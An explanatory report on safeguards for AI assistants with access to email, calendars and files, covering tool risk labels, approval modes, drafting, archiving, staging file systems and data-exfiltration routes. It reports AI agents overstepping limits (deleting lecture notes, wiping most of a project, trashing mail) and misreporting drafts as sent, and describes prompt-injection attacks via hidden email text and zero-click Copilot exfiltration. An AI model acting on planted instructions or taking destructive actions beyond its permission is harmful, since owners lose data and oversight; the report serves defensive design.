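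By default, a program should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. But the labels are only hints, because whoever makes a server also writes its labels and could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a program could use a label that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the project requires programs to distrust labels from unknown servers and leaves them to decide how much weight to give the rest.

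None of the labels records whether anyone can undo an action. "Destructive" comes closest, but Model Context Protocol documentation defines a non-destructive tool as one that makes "only additive updates". Sending an email adds a message, so a developer could honestly label a sending tool "not destructive".

Waghmare and Sufi's rules for converting labels into classes work well for one of Google's tools and poorly for another. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* labels the tool for creating Gmail drafts as neither destructive nor open-world, which the rules convert into R1, the same class as in the table above. Google labels its tool for creating Drive files "not destructive" but open-world, which the rules convert into R4, although an owner can delete a new private file. Google makes a finer distinction in Gmail by providing separate tools, one for adding ordinary Gmail labels and a "sensitive"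 one for marking messages as trash or spam.

Waghmare and Sufi could compare labels and draft classes for 481 of their 536 tools. The two differed for 118, or 24.5%. The labels led to a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison were among the mismatches, because no combination of labels converts into R2, the compensable class. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether an agent would ask for approval. If the draft classes are right, an agent relying on the labels would ask unnecessarily for 41 of these tools and fail to ask when it should for 20. But the review cast considerable doubt on the draft classes, so the comparison is better evidence of what the labels can't express than of how often they are wrong.

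Many tools have no labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none, and each server labelled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov found at least one label on 74% of 98,291 tools, but a single publisher had made 45% of the 98,291 and labelled every one. Without that publisher, the share with a label falls to 52.8%.

Even a correct "destructive" label usually has no effect on whether a program asks for confirmation. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source programs that run models and connect them to tools. In 39, the label made no difference to an ordinary call, because the program either asked for confirmation anyway or ignored the label. The exceptions were Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the labels to decide when to ask, and Qwen Code, which leaves the decision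 to a language model.

Few connectors make up for this with a confirmation step of their own. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools lack one, under a broader definition of "destructive" that includes sending messages.

They also calculated what would happen if programs followed the cautious defaults and asked before every call to a tool without a "safe" label. Across the 25 applications in their sample, destructive tools would run without anyone's approval in 5.4% of application-tool combinations, down from 60.7%. But users would also get many more unnecessary prompts. For tools that looked destructive but weren't, users would have to answer a prompt in 82.6% of combinations, up from 32.5%.

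### Replaying recorded runs

To test whether the classes would do better than a simple rule, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs from two existing tests and calculated where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench has them deal with airline, retail and telecom customers. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is old by the standards of late 2026.

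The simplest rule requires approval before any call that changes something, and a second rule requires it only before severe actions. The researchers compared these with their session guard, which combines the classes with a record of what the agent has done. Once the agent has read data, the guard reclassifies as R4 any call that could send data out of the system, unless every destination is on an approved list. Such calls include fetching a web page, because the request can carry data to the website.

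In 47 runs, the attacker had achieved their goal, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the success to a specific action.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web fetching treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

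The guard's score of 29 out of 29 depends on how it treats fetching web pages. All 11 of the attack actions that it paused and the simple rule missed involved such fetches, and if the guard treats them as ordinary reading, as in the last row, it does no better than the simple rule. The improvement therefore comes from watching where data can go, and the distinction between restorable and irreversible actions contributed nothing measurable to it. Some of the paused attacks might still have gone ahead, since the owner could have approved them. The researchers never tried the guard on a live agent, whose later steps would have changed after a refusal.

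The classes didn't reduce interruptions either, although the researchers had expected them to. Across the harmless runs, the guard made nine more requests than the simple rule, and both averaged about 1.6 requests per run. The agent completed its task in 770 of those runs, and the guard would have interrupted it at least once in 651 of them. Saving a copy before each eligible file edit, to make the edit restorable, would have avoided only one of 1,904 requests, because the harmless runs contained only one such edit.

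The guard did slightly better than the simple rule on AgentDojo's office tasks, which are the closest to a personal assistant's work. It asked for approval 24 times in 40 harmless runs, compared with 28 for the simple rule, and both paused all nine attack actions that the researchers could identify.

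## What does drafting instead of sending prevent, and what does it miss?

Waghmare and Sufi classify sending an email as irreversible and writing a draft as restorable. Once an email is sent, the recipient learns something, may act on it and may hold the owner to it, usually without being able to tell that a program wrote the message. A draft lets the owner check the message first. If nobody reviews an email before it is sent, the recipient will probably discover a mistake before the sender does, as Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* points out.

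### Commitments made by email

An email can create a contract as well as reveal information. The main US state law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed the terms, and a program can also form one with a person. According to the drafters' official comment, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

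So an assistant that writes "yes, we can do it for €1,580" may commit its owner to that price. Whether the sentence is a binding offer or acceptance depends on ordinary contract law. Section 10 lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, but it gives no similar protection to an owner whose own program made the mistake. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is more likely to help her if the customer knew or should have known the price was wrong. The drafters mostly had programs with fixed rules in mind, and their comment leaves room for courts to treat learning systems differently.

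An owner still has this responsibility when she sends her assistant's draft, whether or not she read it first. But drafting gives her a chance to see a promise before she makes it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, which is guidance rather than law, similarly tells users that they remain responsible for any messages Claude sends for them, including those from scheduled tasks.

### From draft to sent message

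A draft-only assistant calls a tool that saves its reply as a draft in the thread instead of sending it. The owner opens the draft, checks it against the message it answers, makes any changes she wants and clicks send. She can also ask a model to edit the draft. In July 2026, Google (2026) announced that people drafting with Gemini in Gmail could type a follow-up instruction, such as to include a deadline, and undo or redo the edits.

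Revising a draft through Claude's connector is more awkward. Anthropic's *Gmail* describes tools for creating and listing drafts, but none for changing or sending an existing one. An owner who asks Claude to correct a price may therefore end up with two drafts, one of them wrong. If she approves a draft and tells Claude to send it, Claude would apparently have to resubmit the text through a separate sending or reply tool, and could change the wording when it does. She can avoid both problems by editing and sending the draft herself in Gmail.

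Besides drafting, a program can hold or delay a send. With a held send, the assistant submits a finished message and the program waits for the owner to allow or refuse it. A delayed send goes out at a set time unless someone cancels it. Gmail's Undo Send is a very short delayed send, not a recall. Gmail waits 5 to 30 seconds after the owner clicks send, depending on her settings, before it sends the message.

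| Arrangement | If the owner does nothing | What she has a chance to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The message stays unsent | Anything visible in the draft, and anything she takes the time to look up |
| Held send | The message stays unsent | Anything the approval prompt shows her |
| Delayed send | The message goes out at the set time | Second thoughts, and mistakes that later news reveals |
| Undo Send | The message goes out within seconds | Slips she notices as she clicks, such as a wrong address or a missing attachment |

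The second column matters most for an assistant that works while its owner is asleep, because neither kind of delay protects someone who isn't looking. Undo Send is also designed for a person who has just clicked a button in Gmail's own website or app, so an owner shouldn't count on it for messages an assistant sends through a connector.

A draft and a held send both stop the message, but a held send prompts the owner to approve or reject it when the assistant is ready, perhaps while she is on the phone. A draft can wait until she has the price list open, and she can fix one word without rejecting the rest. Held sends are easier for makers to apply across many services, since a chat program or a booking site may have no drafts folder. In *Safety and approvals*, the French company Mistral classes tools that send, post or delete as higher risk, and it lets users choose which functions may run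 without approval.

### Invitations and other messages in disguise

A rule that covers only email leaves the assistant several other ways to send something. Anthropic lists managing attendees and answering invitations among Claude's calendar operations, and sharing files among its Drive operations.

An invitation can show every guest the event's title, description, location and guest list. Software can often suppress the notification email, but the event may still appear in the guests' calendars. A reply to an invitation is a message too. Accepting tells the organiser that the owner will come, and declining on her behalf can offend a client just as a curt email would. Sharing a file lets someone read it and usually notifies them.

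Automatic replies make the problem worse, because changing one setting can send a reply to everyone who writes. With a holiday notice, strangers as well as colleagues learn that the owner is away. Claude's listed Gmail tools don't include one for automatic replies, but an agent that works in a browser might be able to open the settings page.

Some of these actions have an equivalent of a draft. The assistant can create an event without guests and let the owner add them, or prepare a document and let her share it. But an acceptance of an invitation can't be saved as a draft, so the assistant can only suggest an answer in the chat and wait.

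### One reply with three mistakes

Nora, a fictional furniture maker, gets an email from a customer, Anna Berg, asking the price of an oak bookcase. Nora asks her assistant to draft a reply. The draft offers €1,580, a price the assistant took from last year's quotation, instead of the correct €1,850. It is addressed to Anna Berger, an architect Nora sometimes works with. Below the new text, it quotes a thread in which Nora's timber supplier tells her what the wood will cost.

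Nora looks at the draft for ten seconds. She would notice a rude tone, a stranger's name in the greeting or a price of €15,800, but she could easily miss all three real mistakes.

€1,580 is a believable price for a bookcase, and nothing in the draft contradicts it, so Nora would have to compare it with her current prices to notice the error. Claude's answers in the chat cite the emails it used, with links where available, so she could discover there that the figure came from an old email. She won't see those citations if she reads the draft in Gmail.

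"Dear Anna" fits both women, so Nora can't tell from the body of the message that the address is wrong and has to read the address itself. This mistake is more likely in a new message or a forward, where the model has to choose the address, than in a reply within the customer's own thread, which normally takes its address from the message it answers.

The quoted thread is probably the easiest to overlook, since Gmail often hides quoted text behind three dots. If the assistant had put the supplier's price into a sentence of its own, Nora would have had a fair chance of spotting it.

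Nora could end up worse off if she corrects only one mistake. As drafted, the email would show an architect some prices she has no use for. If Nora fixes only the address, she makes the cheap offer to the one person who can accept it, and also shows that person her costs. Undo Send might help with the wrong address if she noticed it just after clicking, but it wouldn't help with a price she doesn't check until she writes the invoice.

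Nora would do better to spend her ten seconds checking the address, the figure and the folded text than reading the prose, which a language model usually gets right.

### Drafts that go unread, go unsent or carry an attacker's text

All this assumes that Nora reads the draft. A fluent draft gives her little reason to be suspicious, especially after fifty good ones, and she may send it after reading only the first line. People may still judge a draft more critically than a yes-or-no request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. But those users were programmers reviewing plans for code, and people may not review an email to a customer as carefully.

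Drafting can also cause harm. The landlord in the inbox example wanted an answer that night, so if the owner doesn't find the draft until the next morning, she has missed the deadline, and she can't undo that any more than she could take back a sent email. The risk grows if the assistant reports that it "answered two" messages when it only drafted the replies, because she then has no reason to check for drafts.

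Holding a send for approval has the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a scheduled task that needs approval when nobody is there to give it may wait or finish without using the tool. Anthropic also advises against scheduling any task that sends messages on the owner's behalf. That advice is sensible, but when the owner is away, the safe setting lets the landlord's deadline pass.

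An attacker can also exploit drafts. Engadget describes emails that hide instructions in white text on a white background or in size-zero font. Suppose such an email tells the assistant to include new bank details in any reply about payment. The assistant saves a draft, the owner sends it, and her customer receives the attacker's account number from an address the customer trusts. The owner can prevent this only if she reads that line and recognizes that the account number isn't hers.

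Checking the recipient doesn't help if the recipient is the attacker. An email from a supposed supplier might contain a hidden request for the assistant to quote the owner's latest contract in its reply. That reply would be addressed to the sender as usual, so the problem would be visible only in its text.

According to Anthropic, prompt injection can succeed only if Claude can both read material from outside the owner's trusted sources and take actions that could harm her. A draft-only rule limits the second ability but doesn't remove it. The owner can still be led to send the attacker's text herself, and an assistant that can only draft emails may still be free to invite guests or share files.

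### Claude's Gmail connector, from reading to sending

Anthropic's own product has moved steadily away from drafting. The company first connected Claude to Gmail and Google Calendar in 2025, with read-only access, as Neowin's *Anthropic Claude announces Google Workspace integration and new Research tool* reported. Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* said that Claude could not create or modify emails or calendar events.

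Drafting came next, though the evidence about this stage is thin. *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans*, a blog post by the software company Kylon, implies that until August 2026 the connector could only read messages and prepare drafts. Android Authority (2026) reported that until then Claude could summarise mail but couldn't respond to it, which fits Kylon's account if "respond" means send. Fyxer, which sells a competing email assistant, noted that Google's consent screen already mentioned sending but that Anthropic had not enabled it.

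Fyxer also noticed that Claude could already create, change and delete calendar events. If those events had guests, Claude may have been able to contact outsiders through invitations, even though it couldn't email them at the time.

According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's Microsoft 365 connector gained tools to draft and send email on 7 July 2026, but only for organisations whose administrators consented to the new permissions and enabled them. Sending through Gmail followed in August. Android Authority covered the change on 19 August, and Anthropic announced on X, "Ask Claude to reply to a thread, and it drafts and sends the response", adding that users control when Claude needs their approval. According to an earlier copy of Anthropic's support page, Claude asked by default before sending, replying to or forwarding any email.

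Critics focused on what could happen if owners turned that default off. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, warned that a reply could go out "sight-unseen". TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* quotes one X user who said sending had never been the hard part, and "the hard part is the apology email it sends next". Another feared that Claude would reveal their costs or a client's intellectual property, and said it could apologise but couldn't win the client back. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* recommended a test run and approval for every message. Engadget also recommended leaving approval on, and giving detailed instructions instead of vague ones like "send HR an email explaining my absence". Detailed instructions make Claude less likely to misread a request, but they wouldn't have stopped Nora's assistant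 from finding the wrong quotation.

When these critics wrote in August, Auto mode was an option that owners had to choose. On 22 October, Anthropic said that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. According to the current support page, Claude asks before sending by default "outside Auto mode". This is accurate but easy to misread, because many owners will now be in Auto mode without having chosen it. Those who last chose Manual in a given browser or app stay in Manual there, and Enterprise plans mostly still start in it.

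Under Anthropic's rules, what happens to an email now depends on the mode and the permission for the tool that sends it. In Cowork, which is for longer Claude tasks, the "Skip" mode turns off both the prompts and the automated check.

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Sends | Sends without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Sends |
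| Needs approval | Asks first | Sends, unless an automated check flags the message | Sends |
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first | Asks first |
| Blocked | Doesn't send | Doesn't send | Doesn't send |

In the first row, Auto mode's exception for destructive tools may not apply to sending email, because a developer can honestly label a sending tool "not destructive". If the Gmail tool has that label and the owner once chose "Always allow", the assistant can send email without a prompt or a check.

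The check in the second row has limits too. Anthropic warns that it can miss risky actions, and gives data exfiltration and prompt injection as examples of what it looks for. An offer of €1,580 to the right customer is neither an attack nor a leak, so there is little reason to expect the check to stop it. Claude asks before permanently deleting a file in Cowork in every mode, but there is no such guarantee for sending an email, even though no backup can bring a sent email back.

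Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its default setting. Anthropic tells users to closely monitor work that involves "messages sent as you" or consider switching to Manual, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* also recommends manual approval for sending. A user who looks up the connector on another Anthropic page might think this advice doesn't apply, because that page still describes the connector as read-only and unable to send.

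An owner who wants only drafts can set the sending, replying and forwarding tools to "Blocked" and leave the drafting tool available. "Always ask" is less strict and easier to get wrong. It applies to one tool at a time, so an owner might set it for new messages but forget the reply tool, and a later tap on "Always allow", even on her phone, overrides it. Neither setting applies to Gmail's website, where Claude may still be able to send a message if she lets it use a browser where she is signed in.

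## What does archiving instead of deleting prevent, and what does it miss?

If an assistant wrongly archives an email in Gmail, the user can still find it years later, whereas an email moved to the trash can be recovered for only 30 days. Archiving therefore helps most with mistakes the user is slow to notice. The time available for recovery varies by service because "archive" and "delete" don't mean the same thing everywhere.

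### What mail services do with removed messages

An archived Gmail message stays under All Mail, where the owner can find it by searching for "in:archive". According to Google's *Archive Gmail messages*, the message returns to the inbox if someone replies to it. Muting is riskier because, according to Google's *Mute Gmail messages*, replies to a muted conversation skip the inbox, with exceptions such as a reply addressed only to the owner.

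Gmail keeps a deleted message in the trash for 30 days, then deletes it permanently. The owner can't recover it after that, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. An owner can also permanently delete the message sooner by choosing "Delete forever" or emptying the trash. If an employer or school runs the account, its administrators have another 25 days to restore the message, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. They can't restore deleted drafts, deleted labels or messages deleted from the spam folder.

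Outlook deletes a message in two stages, moving it first to the Deleted Items folder and then to a less visible one called Recoverable Items. On Outlook.com, Microsoft allows 30 days in each. For work accounts, Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online* gives 14 days as the default for the second folder and 30 as the maximum. The limit for Deleted Items varies between organisations. UT Austin's *Recover Deleted Email* gives users 30 days, while Boston University's *Size and Retention Limits* lists no limit.

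Archiving in Outlook moves a message to a folder named Archive, and the owner can move it back. But Outlook's AutoArchive feature moves old mail from the server to a file on one computer, and Microsoft warns that the messages are lost if that computer's drive fails. An owner who tells an assistant to "archive my old mail" almost certainly doesn't mean AutoArchive.

Anthropic lists tools for Claude's Gmail connector that move a message or thread to the trash, but none that delete permanently. If Claude mistakenly deletes an email directly through this connector, the owner therefore has 30 days to notice. The list has no tool specifically for restoring a message from the trash, so the owner may have to do that herself.

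Two other tools on the list can do more damage than you'd expect from their names. One marks messages as spam. Gmail also deletes spam after 30 days, and an administrator can't restore it after that. The other tool deletes labels. The messages survive, but an owner who has spent years labelling her mail by client permanently loses that work.

### Calendar events and cloud files

Calendars have a trash but no archive, and removing an event often affects other people. When an owner deletes an event she created in Google Calendar, it also disappears from the guests' calendars. She can restore it for 30 days, but according to Google's *Delete an event*, the guests then have to reply again and the meeting room may no longer be available. If she deletes a repeating event with the option "This and following events", those events skip the trash and she can't restore them.

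Guests may also think an event is still cancelled after its owner restores it. Google Calendar offers to email them about the cancellation, as GRCC's *Retracting/Deleting an Event in Google Calendar* describes, but it sends them nothing when the event is restored, according to Fellow's *Restoring deleted calendar events in Google Calendar*. In Outlook, the organiser cancels a meeting by sending a cancellation, as Microsoft's *Cancel a meeting* shows. If a user removes someone else's event from her Google Calendar, the organiser is notified that she has declined. An assistant that tidies a calendar should therefore leave events involving other people in place and suggest which ones to remove.

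Files in Google Drive also stay in the trash for 30 days. Recovering an overwritten file depends instead on version history, which keeps the file's earlier contents. For PDFs, images and other files not made in Google's own editors, Google's *Check activity & file versions* warns that Drive may delete a version after 30 days or once there are 100 newer ones. An assistant that saves after every small change could create 100 versions in an afternoon, and Drive might then delete the last good one. The owner can prevent this by marking that version "Keep forever" before the assistant starts. Google Docs, Sheets and Slides have a separate history, but Google's *Find what's changed in a file* says that Google sometimes merges revisions, so the exact version the owner wants may not be there.

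| Item | Time the owner has to restore it | What may be missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Archived email, Gmail or Outlook | No fixed limit | A record of which messages the assistant moved |
| Trashed email, Gmail | 30 days | Nothing, if she acts in time |
| Deleted email, Outlook.com | 30 days, then another 30 | The original folder, if it no longer exists |
| Deleted event, Google Calendar | 30 days, or none for "This and following events" | Guests' replies and perhaps the room |
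| Trashed file, Google Drive | 30 days | Nothing, if she acts in time |
| Overwritten PDF or image, Google Drive | About 30 days or 100 newer versions | Versions that Drive has already removed |

Gemini Spark can archive newsletters, delete Drive files and cancel events, but it has no general undo button. Google tells users to follow a link in Spark's confirmation and reverse the change themselves in Gmail, Drive or Calendar. Google also warns that Gemini can make bulk changes to private to-do items in Google Tasks without asking first.

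### The archived bill

Suppose an electricity bill arrives on 3 November and is due on the 17th. The assistant mistakes it for advertising and archives it. The owner doesn't see it, and in December the company charges her a late fee. She can still find the bill once she knows to look for it, but moving it back to the inbox doesn't cancel the fee.

Putting the bill in the trash would have led to the same fee. Archiving keeps the message but removes it from the inbox, where the owner needs to see anything with a deadline. Gmail's rule about replies is little help here, because a company usually sends a reminder as a new message. The reminder would reach the inbox, but the assistant might archive it for the same reason it archived the bill.

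A filter would repeat the mistake, because Gmail applies filters to every new message that matches, for example by making all mail from one sender skip the inbox. Claude's connector lists a tool for creating filters but none for removing them. If the assistant filters out the electricity company's emails, every later bill will skip the inbox until the owner finds the filter and deletes it.

Microsoft recommends archiving messages the owner has "already answered or acted on", which is a better rule for an assistant than "archive what looks unimportant". An assistant following it would leave the bill in the inbox until she had paid it. Her inbox would be fuller, since an assistant often can't tell whether she has dealt with something outside her email. A daily list of archived messages that mention an amount or a date would help her catch some of the remaining mistakes, if she reads it.

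### Putting 10,000 messages back

An owner has 12,000 messages in her Gmail inbox and has archived another 50,000 over the years. Her assistant misreads a request and archives 10,000 of the messages in her inbox. No message is lost, but those 10,000 are now mixed in with the 50,000 she had archived herself.

Searching by date doesn't separate them, because Gmail searches by when a message arrived, not when it left the inbox. Moving everything back would also return 50,000 messages she had finished with to the inbox. Nor can she restore the whole mailbox to its state that morning. Gmail has no button for this, and UT Austin tells its Outlook users that their mailboxes have no restore points.

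She would find the 10,000 messages more easily in the trash than in the archive, because the trash holds only what she has deleted in the last 30 days and would contain little else. But she would have to notice what had happened within those 30 days.

A label gives her the advantages of both. Before archiving a message, the assistant adds a label such as "Archived by assistant, 12 November". To undo the job, she opens the label, selects all 10,000 messages and moves them to the inbox. The assistant adds the label first because a crash between the two steps then leaves a labelled message in the inbox, which is harmless. If it archived first, a crash could leave an archived message that nothing distinguishes from the other 50,000.

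Claude's connector has the tools for this, although their names suggest that each call handles one message or thread. If so, labelling first would roughly double the number of calls.

A label records which messages moved but not where they came from. That is enough if they all came from the inbox. But in Outlook, an assistant might move messages from twenty project folders into the Archive folder, and the owner would then need a log that lists each message with its original folder. The assistant's closing summary ("I archived 10,000 messages") doesn't include this information. The log should also be stored where the assistant can't change it, because an assistant that can delete labels can delete the label needed to undo its mistake.

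### Letting an assistant write but not delete

For files on a computer, the simplest protection is to let the assistant write files but not delete them. In Claude Cowork, the user chooses a folder for Claude to work in. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three access modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Claude deleted William Baude's lecture notes. In the third mode, it could correct page numbers in a folder of lecture notes but couldn't delete the notes.

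The assistant could still overwrite files, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could damage anything in the chosen folder. The owner can reduce this risk by having the assistant save each edited document under a new name or work on a copy of the folder.

A ban on deletion is also inconvenient when the user wants files deleted. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding program Cursor who turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user would have been safer if the agent had moved the duplicates into a separate folder for him to check and delete.

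### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Staging protects against overwriting as well as deletion. The agent works on what looks like the real folder, but its changes stay separate until the user accepts them. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, does this for every file the agent can reach.

When the agent first opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS makes a copy, and the agent edits the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original on the disk. Renaming only adds an entry to a record of changes. At the end, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes to the real files or aborts, which discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

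YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command changed. If a command had an unexpected effect, the agent can return to the snapshot before it and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so a mistaken return can be undone. Because the changes are separate from the user's files, discarding them doesn't erase other work, as restoring an old copy of a whole folder can. Accepting the changes needs more care, because a commit replaces the original with the agent's copy. A user who has edited the same document in the meantime should compare the two first.

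None of this protects secrets, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone. YoloFS therefore checks reads before they happen. The user can allow or block access to a file or folder, or choose to be prompted when the agent tries to open it. If nobody answers the prompt in time, YoloFS blocks the read.

Programmers already have version control, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the most common system, covers only selected files within a project. Users often exclude large or sensitive files from it. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent could delete along with everything else.

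The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 11 small projects. In each, they asked the agent, without warning it, to run an ordinary command that secretly did damage. One command, meant to check code for errors, deleted source files. A second test had 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | Requests to the user per routine task |
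|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Repaired 8, left 3 for the user to review | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Failed 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Failed 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Failed 9, could not run 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Claude Code repaired no projects at first and then eight with the same underlying model, so the improvement came from showing it what each command had done and letting it undo the changes. When it was shown that the error checker had deleted two files, it wrote that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the earlier snapshot.

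In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, a setup command replaced the project's settings with standard ones, and Claude judged the new settings safe and expected. YoloFS still held those changes back, and the researchers count harm as prevented in all 11 tasks. The files on the disk were unharmed at that point, but no real user then reviewed the changes. A user might have accepted the new settings for the same reason Claude did. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, so there was little to review. The list of changes after a long session could be much harder to check.

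The figure of 0.4 requests per task also omits the user's review at the end, since it counts only the times the agent had to wait for permission. Codex needed just as few requests, because it runs commands in a restricted environment and asks only when a command has to run outside it. So staging adds protection without adding interruptions during the work.

YoloFS runs on Linux and protects files on the user's own machine. It can't hold back an email or a change in Gmail. A mail assistant could imitate it by labelling the messages it wants to move and moving them only after the owner agrees.

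### The case against keeping everything

If nothing is ever deleted, the archive becomes harder to search and storage eventually runs out. A search for one contract might bring up nine years of old drafts and automatic notices, for the assistant as well as the owner. Google says that even files in the Drive trash count towards the owner's storage until it permanently deletes them.

Privacy is the more serious objection to archiving. Old mail contains passport scans, medical results and other people's confidences, which a thief could use long after the owner has stopped needing most of it. Even moving files to the trash may protect them less than people assume. Other people can still open a shared Drive file while it is in the owner's trash, so she has to stop sharing it as well.

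In a lawsuit, the other side can often demand relevant messages, and archiving everything also gives it more to demand. Deleting messages from a work account may not prevent this. Legal searches can cover Microsoft's Recoverable Items folder, and if the employer has placed the mailbox on litigation hold, even messages the user has purged remain available. Someone who expects a lawsuit may also have a duty to keep relevant mail, so an assistant with no information about the dispute could get the user into trouble by deleting mail.

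These are good reasons to delete some things, but the assistant should only propose what to delete and leave the deleting to the owner. Suppose it finds 4,000 old advertising emails from 60 senders. It labels them "Proposed for deletion" and reports how many came from each sender. The owner opens the label, takes out what she wants to keep and deletes the rest in Gmail. She then has 30 days to recover them, unless they are so sensitive that she deletes them forever right away.

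She should check the list of senders instead of reading a few messages at random. If 1% of the batch, or 40 messages, were worth keeping, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). She can read the sixty names in a minute or two, and she is likely to notice her dentist among the shops.

Summer Yue had asked for proposals like these, but her agent could trash the messages itself. With Claude's Gmail connector, an owner who wants only proposals can block the tools that trash messages. The owner should also block the tools that mark messages as spam and the two "sensitive" label tools, which can trash messages or mark them as spam.

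## How can private data leave the account, and what limits it?

Besides email, invitations and shared files, private data can leave an account through forwarding rules, web requests and web forms.

### Routes out of an account

| Route | What can leave | Why the owner may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent or forwarded email | The text, the quoted thread and any attachments | It looks like ordinary correspondence |
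| Automatic forwarding rule | Every later message the rule covers | The assistant changes one setting, and there is no draft to review |
| Calendar invitation | The event's title, description and guest list | It looks like scheduling |
| Shared link | A whole file or folder, including later additions | The file stays where it was |
| Web request | Text contained in the address of a page or image | A program can load the address without a click |
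| Web form | Whatever the assistant enters | The owner may see only the confirmation page |

A forwarding rule can do more harm than a single email because it keeps forwarding new mail, including password-reset links, until someone removes it. The rule is stored in the mailbox, so disconnecting the assistant doesn't stop it.

Web requests are the hardest route to notice. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the site receives that text whenever a program loads the address. An assistant can therefore disclose a password by loading a picture whose address contains it. Running the assistant on the owner's computer does not close any of these routes.

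In December 2026, researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, described three flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a hostile email could make Copilot leak any mail, documents and financial information the employee had access to. Copilot only had to process the email while handling a normal request. The employee didn't have to open it, click a link or approve anything.

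Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the attacks, and its limits on outgoing requests had gaps. Private data could leave when Microsoft's own search engine loaded an image or when its servers processed a document Copilot had created. It could also leave from a code environment that should have had no open network access. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by mid-November, and Cato knew of no customers who had been attacked.

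*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. This is evidence that criminals have started trying such attacks too, but not that they have succeeded in stealing data.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an assistant is exposed to this kind of theft when it combines three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content to make the assistant collect private data and send it to the attacker.

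An inbox assistant can usually access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. The mailbox alone supplies both the private data and the untrusted content. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent this kind of data theft, but an assistant that can't read its owner's mail is useless, and one that ignores strangers can't handle a new customer. The remaining option is to limit how the assistant communicates.

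Willison doubts that products for detecting planted instructions solve the problem. Vendors often claim their products catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

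- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes something or communicates externally.

A new session starts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot" that receives a spam email with instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Each permitted pair of properties stops this theft in a different way. The drawbacks in the last column are inferences from the design.

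| Properties | What the inbox assistant does | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers, or a new landlord |
| A and C | Reads anything, but has no access to private data | Answers that depend on her earlier mail |
| A and B | Reads everything, but writes only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

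The last row, whose second option is "draft rather than send", suits most owners best. The first row protects less than it appears to, because a trusted sender can forward a stranger's text, and a thief who takes over a friend's account can write from the friend's address.

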